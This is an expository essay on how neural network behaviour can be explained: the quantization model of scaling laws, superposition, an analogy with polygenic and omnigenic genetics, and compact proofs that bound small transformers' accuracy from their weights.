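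The number of learned skills, n, isn't directly observable, so the model relates it to the number of parameters and the amount of training data. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the remaining loss falls as N^−a. For data, suppose a network needs a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it. In a training set of D examples, about D·pₖ require skill k, so the rarest skill the network can learn has a rank proportional to D^(1/(a+1)). The remaining loss then falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). With a = 1, halving the remaining loss takes twice the parameters but four times the data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits in one formula, in which the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available, because repeating text adds no new rare skills.

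### Five hundred parity problems

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on data built to fit it. Solving a parity problem means determining whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. They made 500 such problems, each using a different set of three bits out of 100. Additional control bits indicated which problem to solve, and the frequencies of the problems followed a power law with a = 0.4. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and varied the training set size from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

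The loss on each problem stayed level for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly from the most frequent problem to the least, and the average over all the problems fell smoothly along an approximate power law. So the average loss can fall smoothly even when the network learns each problem suddenly.

The exponents matched the theory less well. The networks learned rare problems faster than predicted, because learning time scaled as a problem's frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1. As a result, the loss fell with training time at an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. If the formula is this far off on data designed for it, forecasts for ordinary text need wide margins of error.

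### Clustering the predictions of Pythia

For language, Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on about 10 million tokens. They estimated the exponent of 0.083 from the six smaller models because the largest didn't fit the curve. The losses don't form two groups, one for solved and one for unsolved tokens, as they would if each token needed one skill and every skill had the same effect. The loss on some tokens drops sharply at one model size, but on most it falls at several.

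The researchers use two terms from genetics. A monogenic token depends on one skill, as cystic fibrosis depends on one gene, and a polygenic token benefits from many skills. Most tokens would have to be polygenic for the model to hold, and the researchers admit that it might be simpler to assume that networks learn gradually.

They then looked for the skills themselves. If the network uses the same module for two predictions, the gradients of their losses should be similar. They computed gradients for 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and sorted the tokens into 400 groups by the angles between their gradients. Many groups made sense. For example, one contained predictions of the next number in a sequence, although the numbers differed. Most groups contained a single repeated token, usually predicted for the same reason each time.

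The sizes of the groups should follow the assumed power law. With a = 0.083, a plot of size against rank on logarithmic scales should have a slope of −1.083. The team repeated the clustering with different numbers of groups and measured a slope of about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they consider this roughly compatible with the prediction.

That is a weak test, partly because the same method gave a slope of about −1.1 on the parity problems, where the true slope was −1.4. An uncertainty of 0.2 is also large for a forecast of loss. If the slope is between −1.04 and −1.44, a is between 0.04 and 0.44, so doubling the number of skills could remove anything from 3% to 26% of the remaining loss. The clusters also contain only predictions that the smallest model already gets right, whereas the remaining loss depends on the skills that model lacks.

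### What the average hides

The skill distribution is an extremely short explanation, since one exponent and a few constants are enough to predict the average loss of a network nobody has trained yet. Michaud and colleagues suggest that it could also help forecast new capabilities, if someone could estimate how often a skill would improve predictions on the training text. With a = 1, a skill a hundred times rarer than another has ten times its rank, so a network would need ten times as many parameters to learn it. With a = 0.083, the network would need about 70 times as many.

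Such a forecast relies on the network learning skills strictly in order, which is hard to check from the loss. If a = 1, learning skill 101 instead of skill 100 changes the share of tokens whose skill is missing by about one in a million. Two networks can therefore have nearly the same loss but different abilities. For a safety case, the quantization model could at most support a claim about average loss on text like the training data. It can't be used to tell whether a network has learned a particular dangerous skill.

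The quantization model also doesn't describe how skills combine on one input. Suppose two skills apply to the same tokens, and the loss is 3 nats without either. If either skill is enough for the right answer, the first one learned removes all 3 nats. If both are necessary, all 3 nats disappear only once the second is learned. If their effects add up, each might remove half. In the first two cases, a skill's usefulness depends on which skills the network has already learned, so the skills have no fixed order of usefulness. This is a serious problem for networks with many overlapping heuristics, where these cases seem to be common.

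### Overlapping features as a rival explanation

Other explanations of scaling laws don't involve missing skills. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied small networks like those in *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which many features share a layer of width m. They controlled how much superposition the networks used by changing how strongly training shrinks or enlarges the weights.

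With weak superposition, a network represents about the m most frequent features well and ignores the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features, which is the same sum as in the quantization model. The loss therefore follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, but the features' directions overlap. The loss comes from interference, which depends on the squared overlap between pairs of directions. For directions spread evenly in a space of m dimensions, the squared overlap averages about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. Liu and colleagues found this relationship whether feature frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or linearly. It no longer holds when a few features are far more common than all the others.

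They then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The squared overlaps in the unembedding shrank roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. The estimated exponent for the Chinchilla models was −0.88 ± 0.06.

This exponent can't be compared directly with the 0.083 for Pythia, which is for parameters instead of width. The Pythia exponent also describes the mean loss as a whole, while Liu and colleagues first separated out a constant for the uncertainty in language itself. For the Chinchilla models, a fit that separates out such a constant gives an exponent of 0.35 in the number of parameters. If that were the right value of a, the clusters should have had a slope of −1.35. The measured slope of −1.24 is slightly closer to this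 than to the −1.083 implied by Pythia's exponent, but the clustering is too imprecise to show which exponent is right.

The superposition account has gaps too. The toy networks have no transformer layers, so they cover the loss from representing features but not the loss from computing with them. Liu and colleagues suppose that the loss from computing shrinks with depth at a similar rate, and they did not study how loss falls with more data. Their result still matters for explaining a network by its skills. If a larger network improves mainly because its features interfere less, a smaller one may already represent a feature, but too noisily to use it. A failed test then wouldn't show that the feature is absent.

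An older explanation treats learning as approximation. If the data lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface, a larger network can fit the surface in finer detail, and the exponent depends on the number of dimensions. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) combines this account with the quantization model, which it recovers as a limiting case. In the paper's version, networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel rather than one by one.

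### Whether networks learn skills one at a time

Evidence since 2023 is mixed on whether models learn skills suddenly. Nikankin and colleagues found that the arithmetic neurons in Pythia-6.9B took shape gradually. But *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) cites work that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average had hidden. It adds that a sudden improvement on a task could come from one new computation or from several partial ones. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues that the quanta found by clustering often don't correspond to skills that people can interpret, and that the original model ignores how skills build on one another because it treats quanta as independent.

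Minniti and colleagues keep the discrete skills but drop the independence. In their version, the time a network takes to learn a skill is proportional to

difficulty / frequency,

where the difficulty depends on the skills it already has. Learning to compute x⁸ is easier for a network that can already square numbers. Suppose that 10% of examples need a skill of difficulty 5 and 4% need one of difficulty 1. The first takes 50 units of time and the second 25, so the network learns the rarer skill first. If the second is a stepping stone that lowers the difficulty of the first to 1, the first then takes only 10.

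One experiment tested this on parity problems that build on one another. When the composite problems appeared in training about as often as the simpler ones they build on, the network learned the simpler ones first. When the composite problems appeared five times as often, the network learned most of them first, apparently by direct shortcuts. The order of learning therefore depends on the training data as well as the logic of the task.

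They also trained a three-layer transformer on 300 examples of writing numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. From its training history they extracted 13 candidate skills and built a substitute model around them. The substitute has 36% of the transformer's parameters and chooses the same next word as the transformer 85% of the time. Unlike a frequency curve, it gives some indication of what the transformer hasn't learned. The parts associated with zeros inside a number, as in 3002, were only weakly active, and the transformer made its worst mistakes on such numbers.

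Minniti and colleagues then wrote a short program for the task, trained a model with the program's structure, and used that model's internal activity as an additional training target for a new transformer. Accuracy on numbers with internal zeros rose from 62% to 89%. But they already knew the procedure for naming numbers, and they haven't tried the method on ordinary text. They also haven't shown that changing a skill in the substitute corresponds to changing a mechanism in the original transformer.

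## Complex traits in genetics: explanation when thousands of genes each matter a little

Michaud and colleagues borrowed the words monogenic and polygenic from genetics, a field that has dealt with many small causes for more than a century. A trait is a characteristic that varies between people, such as height or having schizophrenia. Some traits are monogenic, meaning they have one main genetic cause. Huntington's disease, for example, occurs only in people with a particular mutation in one gene. Height and common diseases are polygenic. Geneticists found thousands of places in the genome (a person's complete DNA) that each have a tiny effect on them, rather than the handful of important genes they had expected.

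### Fisher's model of many small effects

In the early 1900s, followers of Gregor Mendel studied traits that come in distinct kinds. Their opponents thought Mendel's theory couldn't explain traits like height, which vary continuously. As Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) recount in *An Expanded View of Complex Traits*, the statistician R. A. Fisher settled the dispute in 1918. He showed that if many genes affect a trait, random inheritance produces a continuous bell curve.

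A variant is a position in the DNA where people differ, and the alternative versions are called alleles. Because most chromosomes come in pairs, a person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given allele. If gᵢ is the number of copies at position i and aᵢ is the effect of each copy, then

trait = constant + a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₙgₙ + e,

where e stands for environment and chance. A transformer's logit is a sum of contributions in much the same way. Heritability is the share of the trait's variance that comes from the genetic part of the sum.

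Suppose n variants are equally common, have equal effects and together produce a fixed amount of variance. Each then accounts for 1/n of that variance, and its effect is proportional to 1/√n. With a hundred times as many variants, each effect is a tenth of the size. Fisher's infinitesimal model is the limit as n grows without bound. It describes inheritance well, and plant and animal breeders have used it successfully without knowing which genes were involved.

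A disease that people either have or don't have requires one more step. Wray, Wijmenga and colleagues (2018), in *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model*, give a toy example with 100 positions that affect a disease. Each risk allele has a frequency of 10%, so the average person carries 20. The disease affects 1% of people, and half of the variance in liability, the underlying tendency to develop it, is genetic. If people become ill when their liability passes a threshold, these settings imply the following risks:

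| Risk alleles carried | Chance of disease |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05% |
| 25 | 1.7% |
| 30 | 18% |
| 35 | 60% |

Every allele adds the same amount to the liability. But five more alleles raise the risk by less than 2 percentage points for someone who has 20, and by more than 40 points for someone who has 30. Similarly, equal additions to a logit can change the probability by very different amounts.

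### What genome-wide association studies found

A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, tests variants across the whole genome to see which are more common in people with a disease, or in taller people. Most of these variants are single-letter differences in the DNA, known as SNPs. A study that tested a million SNPs at the usual 5% level would produce about 50,000 false positives, so geneticists usually require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Weak effects pass this threshold only in very large samples. *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* (Subirana-Granés, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of insomnia in more than a million people that found 202 significant loci, or regions of the genome. Earlier studies with about 110,000 people had found three.

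The significant loci explained surprisingly little. By 2010, researchers had found 18 for type 2 diabetes, which explained 6% of the expected heritability, and 40 for height, which explained 5%. Geneticists called the rest the missing heritability. Most of it turned out to come from common variants whose effects were too small to pass the significance threshold. Boyle and colleagues cite a later study of height that found 697 significant loci, which explained 16% of the variance. All common variants together accounted for 86% of the expected heritability.

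These variants are also spread over most of the genome. By one estimate that Boyle and colleagues cite, between 71% and 100% of the genome's one-million-letter stretches contribute to the heritability of schizophrenia. They estimated that 62% of common SNPs are associated with height, many of them only because people tend to inherit them together with a nearby variant that affects it. Allowing for this, they estimated that more than 100,000 variants independently affect height. The median SNP is associated with a height difference of 0.14 mm, compared with 1.43 mm for the median statistically significant SNP.

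Sorting the genes by function didn't shorten the explanation much. Genes for the nervous system contributed somewhat more to schizophrenia than expected from their number, but broad categories contributed more in total. The largest category, genes for proteins that bind to other proteins, contributed the most. The clearest pattern was that DNA inactive in the relevant tissue contributed little or nothing.

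### Core and peripheral genes

Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model to explain why so much of the genome affects a complex trait. In their model, a modest number of core genes affect the trait directly. The other genes active in the relevant cells are peripheral, and affect the trait only by changing how the core genes work. Genes regulate one another in dense networks, so almost any active gene is a few steps from a core gene. If peripheral genes outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more, their small effects can add up to most of the heritability.

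Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) turned this into equations in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*. Let xⱼ be the expression of core gene j, meaning how much of its product the cell makes, and γⱼ its direct effect on the trait. For M core genes,

trait = average + γ₁(x₁ − x̄₁) + … + γ_M(x_M − x̄_M) + ε,

where x̄ⱼ is the average expression of gene j and ε covers everything else. The genetic variance of the trait then has three parts:

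Σ γⱼ² Vⱼ(near) + Σ γⱼ² Vⱼ(far) + Σ 2γⱼγₖCⱼₖ.

The first term comes from variants near the core genes, and the second from variants elsewhere, which mostly act through peripheral genes. The third term sums over all pairs of core genes, and Cⱼₖ measures how much genetic differences make the two genes' expression rise and fall together. In studies of gene expression, distant variants account for roughly 70% of the heritability, though individual estimates range from about 60% to 90%.

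Suppose a trait has 100 core genes, each with γ = 1 and a genetic variance of 1, of which 0.3 comes from nearby variants. If the genes vary independently, the total variance is 100 and nearby variants account for 30% of it. If instead every pair has a covariance of 0.1, each of the 4,950 pairs adds 0.2, which raises the total to 1,090. Nearby variants then account for only 30 of the 1,090, or less than 3%. So weak coordination between core genes is enough for peripheral genes to account for nearly all the heritability.

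It isn't clear that real core genes are coordinated in this way. In the data Liu and colleagues examined, positive and negative genetic correlations between genes were about equally common. The positive and negative pairs would cancel out unless the signs of the correlations tended to match the directions of the genes' effects on the trait.

The best example is LDL cholesterol, whose biology is well understood. Mutations in about ten genes cause inherited disorders of LDL levels. A genome-wide association study found 57 significant regions, which include seven of these genes. But the 57 regions together explain only about 20% of the heritability, whereas all common variants explain about 80%. Most of the inherited differences in LDL levels between people therefore come from other parts of the genome, although the core genes show how the body handles cholesterol.

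### Objections to core genes

Wray and colleagues accept that thousands of variants matter but doubt that only a few genes have a core role. They argue that organisms have many backup systems, and point out that apparently healthy people carry around 100 mutations that disable a gene. A disease could therefore have many core genes, and with enough of them it would be indistinguishable from a disease with none. They also think the word "omnigenic" is unnecessary because "infinitesimal" and "polygenic" already describe the same pattern of effects.

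Boyle and colleagues found it puzzling that effects were only weakly concentrated in relevant genes. Wray and colleagues argue that this is expected when the functions of many genes are still unknown or wrongly recorded. They also deny that a large effect identifies an important gene. Many approved drugs act on genes whose common variants have only small effects on risk, because a drug can change a gene's activity far more than a common variant does.

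The dispute mattered for how to spend research money. Boyle and colleagues recommended sequencing the protein-coding parts of the genome to find rare variants with large effects, which might reveal more core genes. Wray and colleagues preferred larger GWAS samples and replied that sequencing studies had found little so far. One study of 4,877 people with schizophrenia, for example, didn't identify any gene with an excess of rare variants.

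The 2019 paper answers some of this. It no longer defines core genes by effect size, and it proposes a mechanism, which the infinitesimal model lacks. But its definition makes PCSK9, an important target for cholesterol drugs, a peripheral gene, because PCSK9 acts by breaking down the product of another gene. Liu and colleagues also suspect that schizophrenia has a very large number of core genes, none with a large effect. That is close to what Wray and colleagues had suggested, and it would make the core much less useful as a short explanation.

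### Attempts to test the model

Testing the model requires a list of core genes that doesn't depend only on the GWAS results the model is supposed to explain. In a review first released as a manuscript in 2024, Subirana-Granés and colleagues describe methods that look for modules, groups of genes whose expression changes together. Researchers then check whether a whole module is associated with a trait. In one schizophrenia study, a set of genes connected to TCF4 was still associated with schizophrenia after the researchers excluded all variants in TCF4 itself, so other genes in the set must contribute. Some module-finding methods split a table of gene activity into a product of two smaller tables, much as Shafran and colleagues did with neurons.

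Ratajczak, Heinig and Falter-Braun (2025), in *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits*, tested the model more directly on ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease. They started with 379 genes that cause related inherited disorders. A neural network called Speos learned to recognise similar genes from GWAS results, gene expression and maps of gene interactions. The known genes and Speos's most confident predictions made up a set of 693 core genes. The team classed the 16,117 genes that Speos never selected as peripheral and left out the uncertain ones in between.

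They then used data from experiments that had raised or lowered the activity of single genes in cells. About a third of these changes affected the core genes differently from the peripheral ones. Genes chosen from the GWAS alone, or at random, did not show this pattern. This supports the idea that peripheral genes can affect many core genes in a coordinated way. However, Speos picks genes partly for their connections, so some of the coordination may come from this selection. Ratajczak and colleagues describe the result as qualitative, and the size of the effects on the disease is still unknown.

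They also simulated changing two core genes at once, using a second neural network trained on experiments with pairs of genes. This network often predicted a combined effect different from the sum of the separate effects. If experiments confirm this, the additive formula above is incomplete. The claim that almost everything affects everything may also need limits. *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects in complex trait evolution* argues that gene networks consist of partly separate modules, which keep many side effects within one pathway.

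### A score that predicts without explaining

Geneticists can predict a trait without deciding which genes are core. A polygenic score is the sum from Fisher's model, with effects estimated by a GWAS. In this constructed example, four variants affect height:

| Variant | Effect per copy | Copies in Anna | Copies in Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.4 mm | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 mm | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | +0.3 mm | 0 | 2 |
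| 4 | +0.1 mm | 1 | 2 |

Anna's score is 2.8 − 0.6 + 0 + 0.1 = 2.3 mm, and Ben's is 0 − 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.2 mm, so the score predicts that Anna will be 2.1 mm taller, other things being equal. Real scores are calculated the same way from far more variants. Ma and Zhou (2021) note that using only the few significant SNPs isn't optimal, because variants below the significance threshold also carry information.

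The calculation doesn't depend on what the variants do. Variant 1 could affect bone growth or appetite, or sit next to a variant that does. The score can therefore predict part of the variation in a trait while leaving its mechanism unknown. It is also a long explanation, since the user needs the full table of effects. The omnigenic model, by contrast, can be described in a paragraph but can't predict anyone's height.

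### Loss of accuracy in other populations

Most GWAS participants have had European ancestry, and the scores are less accurate for people of other ancestries. One reason is that a score often relies on a marker instead of the variant that causes the effect. Suppose a causal allele adds 1 mm. In one population, 90% of chromosomes with the marker also have the causal allele, compared with 10% of those without it. A GWAS there would estimate the marker's effect as 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 mm. In another population, the figures are 50% and 40%, so the marker's effect is only 0.1 mm. A score based on the first population would overstate the marker's effect eightfold in the second, even though the causal allele adds 1 mm in both.

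For traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes, polygenic scores based on European data lose accuracy in people with African ancestry. *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores in ancestry divergent populations* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) estimates that differences in allele frequencies and in which variants people inherit together can explain 70 to 80% of this loss.

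Another possibility is that the causal effects themselves differ. Mathieson (2021), in *The omnigenic model and polygenic prediction of complex traits*, argues that the omnigenic model explains why the effects of most GWAS variants vary between populations. A peripheral variant acts through a chain of other genes, and its effect may change if any part of that chain differs. *Generalizability of GWA-Identified Genetic Risk Variants for Metabolic Traits to Populations from the Arabian Peninsula* applies this idea to Arab populations, whose way of life changed rapidly once oil brought wealth. A variant might have the same immediate effect in these populations as in Europeans but a different effect on metabolism.

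Wang and colleagues estimate that such differences account for at most 20 to 30% of the loss, at least for the traits they studied. The share could be larger for traits in which genes interact. In simulations from *Influence of Genetic Interactions on Polygenic Prediction*, accuracy fell much more between populations when the trait depended on interactions. Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues showed in *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* (2020) that factors other than ancestry also affect accuracy.

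### From genes to features

Interpretability researchers have borrowed a few words from genetics but don't seem to have developed the comparison. Geneticists have used interpretability, though. *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits* (2024) trains networks to predict traits from DNA and uses interpretability methods to find the variants that matter. Its significance test tends to miss small effects, so the long tail of variants that each matter a little is a problem there too.

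The following comparisons are therefore suggestions, with no published source behind them:

| Genetics | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Variant | Feature |
| Trait | Behaviour, such as the logit of one answer |
| Core gene | Mechanism that acts directly on the output |
| Peripheral gene | Feature that acts through other features |
| Pleiotropy (one variant affects several traits) | Feature with several roles |
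| Variants that people inherit together | Features that tend to be active together |
| Polygenic score | Weighted sum of features that predicts a behaviour |

The last two rows suggest a risk for safety work. Suppose a developer predicts harmful answers from a weighted sum of features, with weights estimated on ordinary conversations. Some of those features may only be markers that usually occur with the real cause. On unusual prompts the two may occur separately, and the prediction would fail the way a polygenic score does in a new population.

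Liu and colleagues' definition of core genes implies that once the state of those genes is fixed, changing the peripheral ones should make no difference to the trait. Researchers could test a transformer in the same way, by holding a set of mechanisms that act directly on the output at their normal activity, changing everything else and checking whether the answer stays the same. But nearly every part of a transformer has some direct effect on the output, so a strict definition would make almost the whole network core, which is the outcome Wray and colleagues warned about.

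Pleiotropy, in which one variant affects several traits, matters for editing. Boyle and colleagues expect almost any variant that is active in a tissue to have weak effects on every disease involving that tissue. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 helps with both sums and the dates of journal volumes, so suppressing it to change one behaviour would also change the other.

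Boyle and colleagues also calculate how small changes can accumulate. If 100,000 variants each add 0.15 mm per copy, and the "tall" alleles become more common by half a percentage point, average height rises by

2 × 100,000 × 0.005 × 0.15 mm = 150 mm.

No single variant would have changed noticeably. Further training might similarly alter a model's behaviour through thousands of slight changes that a search for the most altered feature would miss.

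### Where the comparison breaks down

Heritability is about differences between people, so a gene that everyone has in the same form contributes nothing to it, even if everyone needs that gene. Similarly, a feature that is equally active on every prompt can't explain why a network's answers differ, even if ablating it would ruin all of them. Interpretability researchers usually want to know how one network works, and a breakdown of the variance in its answers explains only part of that.

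The long tails may also have different origins. Liu and colleagues point out that natural selection tends to remove variants with large harmful effects, so the most important genes can contribute less to heritability than their role would suggest. Training doesn't remove a weight for having a large useful effect. Turner and colleagues attribute the long list of virtual weights in their one-layer transformer mainly to the choice of units. Two dictionaries trained on the same network can contain different features. Geneticists mostly avoid this problem, since two laboratories that sequence the same person should find the same variants.

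Geneticists also benefit from recombination. When the body makes egg and sperm cells, paired chromosomes exchange segments, and over many generations this separates variants that aren't close together. Each allele therefore occurs alongside many combinations of others, and a GWAS can estimate its average effect across them. No similar process separates the features of a language model. "Texas" and "Austin" features, for example, will often be active together because the words occur together in text.

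Interactions are far easier to measure in a network than in genetics, because researchers can change any feature and rerun the same prompt with everything else unchanged. Wray and colleagues think that distinguishing additive effects from interactions in disease liability would take impossibly large samples. In a network, four runs are enough to measure how two features interact on one prompt: with both features, with each one alone, and with neither.

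Researchers could also imitate recombination by ablating random combinations of parts. Take the earlier example of three heads that each add 2 to a logit, with a backup that adds 1.4 if any head is missing. Ablating one head lowers the logit by only 0.6. Now suppose each of the other two heads is present half the time, at random. Both are present in a quarter of the runs, where the loss is still 0.6. In the rest, the backup is already active and the loss is the full 2. The average is

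¼ × 0.6 + ¾ × 2 = 1.65,

which is much closer to what the head contributes. The price is that random ablation can put a network into states that no prompt would produce, whereas the combinations that geneticists study come from living people.

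## Proving a small transformer's accuracy from its weights

The explanations of networks described so far can fail without warning, as a polygenic score can in a new population, because none of them limits how wrong it can be. A proof provides such a limit. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses an understanding of how some very small transformers work to prove that they answer at least a certain share of inputs correctly.

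The models receive four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, a residual stream of 32 dimensions and no MLP. The team trained 151 of them from different random starting points. Because there are only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, the team could also test every one, and found an average accuracy of 99.92%.

### How the models find the largest number

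The attention head attends mostly to large numbers. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by an average of 1.24, which multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The head then copies whatever it attends to. When it attends fully to a number, that number's logit is about 22 above the average of the others.

For the input 12, 50, 7, 48, these averages imply that 50 gets 92% of the attention and 48 gets 8%, so 50 leads 48 by about 18 logits. Inputs with numbers just below the maximum are harder. For 49, 50, 49, 49, the three 49s together get 47% of the attention, and 50 leads by only about 1.5 logits. The last number also has a small direct effect on the logits, typically around 2.5, which may be enough to cause a mistake.

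### From every input to three numbers at a time

A proof in this study has two parts. The first is a program C that takes a model's weights and outputs a number. The second is a mathematical argument that, for every model M of this design,

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M.

Running the program on a particular model then gives a certified lower bound on its accuracy. The argument is short and covers all the models at once, so the length of a proof is essentially the number of arithmetic operations in the program. (The argument treats this arithmetic as exact. Computers round their results, and Gross and colleagues leave that gap to later work.)

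A program that always outputs 0 is valid and takes no computation, but its bound is useless, or vacuous. At the other extreme, the brute-force proof runs the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

The team's cubic proof avoids most of this work by using the structure of attention. Before the attention weights are scaled to add up to 1, their total is some positive number. Multiplying the right answer's lead over a given wrong answer by this total gives a sum with one term for each number in the input. (This ignores some small effects of position, which the proof covers by assuming the worst order.) If 12 contributes p to the sum and 7 contributes q, then p + q is at least twice the smaller of the two. So if the model is right on both 12, 50, 12, 48 and 7, 50, 7, 48, it must also be right on 12, 50, 7, 48.

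The program therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This takes about 34 million (2²⁵) operations and certifies an accuracy of 95.3% on average. This certified bound is lower than the true accuracy because one failed check leaves every input that depends on it uncertified, even if the model gets most of them right.

The cubic proof avoids more computation on longer inputs. For inputs of 20 numbers, the brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and certified an average accuracy of 88.4% for models trained on that task.

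### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies in all, most of them cheaper than the cubic proof. The cheaper ones can't consider three numbers together, so they split the lead into parts and take the worst case of each part separately. In this constructed example, f depends on the largest and last numbers, and g depends on the largest number and a third one:

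| Largest number | f | g | Lead (f + g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −5 | 5.9 to 6.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 51 | 5 | −4.1 to −3.9 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

The lead is never below 0.9, but adding the worst f (−5) to the worst g (−4.1) gives a bound of −9.1. This bound is too low because the two worst cases occur with different largest numbers. Moving the average of g into f fixes this. For both largest numbers, f plus the average of g is 1, and the rest of g is at worst −0.1, so the bound becomes 0.9.

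This works only if g hardly depends on the third number, which the researchers knew from studying the models. It raised the certified accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% at about the same cost. The table compares some of the strategies, with costs rounded to the nearest power of 2:

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
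| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Simplified attention, cheaper error bound | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The simplified versions replace the table of attention scores between all pairs of numbers with one pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next one in the real table, but the proof still has to allow for the difference between the pattern and the table.

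Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. For the same type of proof, the bounds were tighter for models whose attention was closer to the single pattern, but this closeness explained at most 41% of the variation between models. A more accurate explanation therefore seems to give a tighter bound for the same amount of work.

### Unexplained dimensionality

The last column of the table is the team's measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. Unexplained dimensionality is the number of free values that a proof still has to look up once its assumptions about the model's structure are in place. The brute-force proof treats the model as one huge table with 64 logits for each of 64⁴ inputs, which makes 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof splits the model into five smaller tables, such as how much each number attends to each other number. By my count of their sizes, these have

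3 × 64² + 2 × 4 × 64 = 12,800

entries, which fits the reported 2¹⁴.

Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter. Gross and colleagues conclude that understanding a model makes shorter proofs possible. They point out that they couldn't shorten the part about how the head's matrices copy a number, which they understood least.

However, a model of this size has only 8,320 weights, fewer than the 12,800 entries in the five tables, so the cubic proof greatly compresses the model's behaviour without compressing the model itself. Only the proofs with about 2¹² unexplained dimensions leave clearly fewer values unexplained than the model has weights.

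### Structureless noise

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is what the team calls structureless noise, the small leftovers that an explanation doesn't cover and that follow no known pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 terms, each of which changes a logit by at most 0.01. If they all push the same way, their total is

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 logits.

If each is 0.01 in size and their signs are independent, the typical total is

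√10,000 × 0.01 = 1 logit.

A lead of 18 logits would easily exceed the second total but not the first. A proof has to allow for the first total unless it can rule it out. Adding up the actual terms would give the true total for one input, but the terms can change from input to input, and adding them up for every input would take as much computation as brute force.

Gross and colleagues had this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices. Simplifying the product to one pattern leaves a small error. Simplifying each matrix first takes less computation, but the proof must then assume that the separate errors combine in the worst way. That assumption made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound vacuous. The researchers suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't add up.

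The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work, thinks proofs will be unworkable for large networks in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that it is generally hard to prove that something lacks structure. For example, the digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros. ARC prefers estimates that assume independence until someone points out a pattern.

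This problem is probably worst for networks with many overlapping heuristics. The models that find the largest number in their input have one dominant mechanism and little else. Turner and colleagues could remove 149 million virtual weights from their one-layer language model with almost no effect on the loss, but a proof that ignored those weights would have to bound their worst possible combined effect.

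### Modular addition and group operations

Later proofs covered networks with non-linear neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds numbers on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had checked what its MLP computes by trying every input, without explaining how. Yip and colleagues found that its 512 neurons approximate integrals of the form

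∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, ReLU sets negative values to zero, k is one of a few fixed frequencies, and c is a candidate answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the rectangles together approximate the area under the curve.

After separating out a part that is easy to handle exactly, the team showed that the slope of the remaining curve never exceeds 2. This limits the error of each rectangle for any inputs, so the program needs to go through the neurons only once instead of trying all 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers. It certified a relative error of at most 48 to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3 to 5%. The bound is loose because the proof can't account for errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles. The bound is also on the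 MLP's error, so it doesn't certify how many sums the model gets right.

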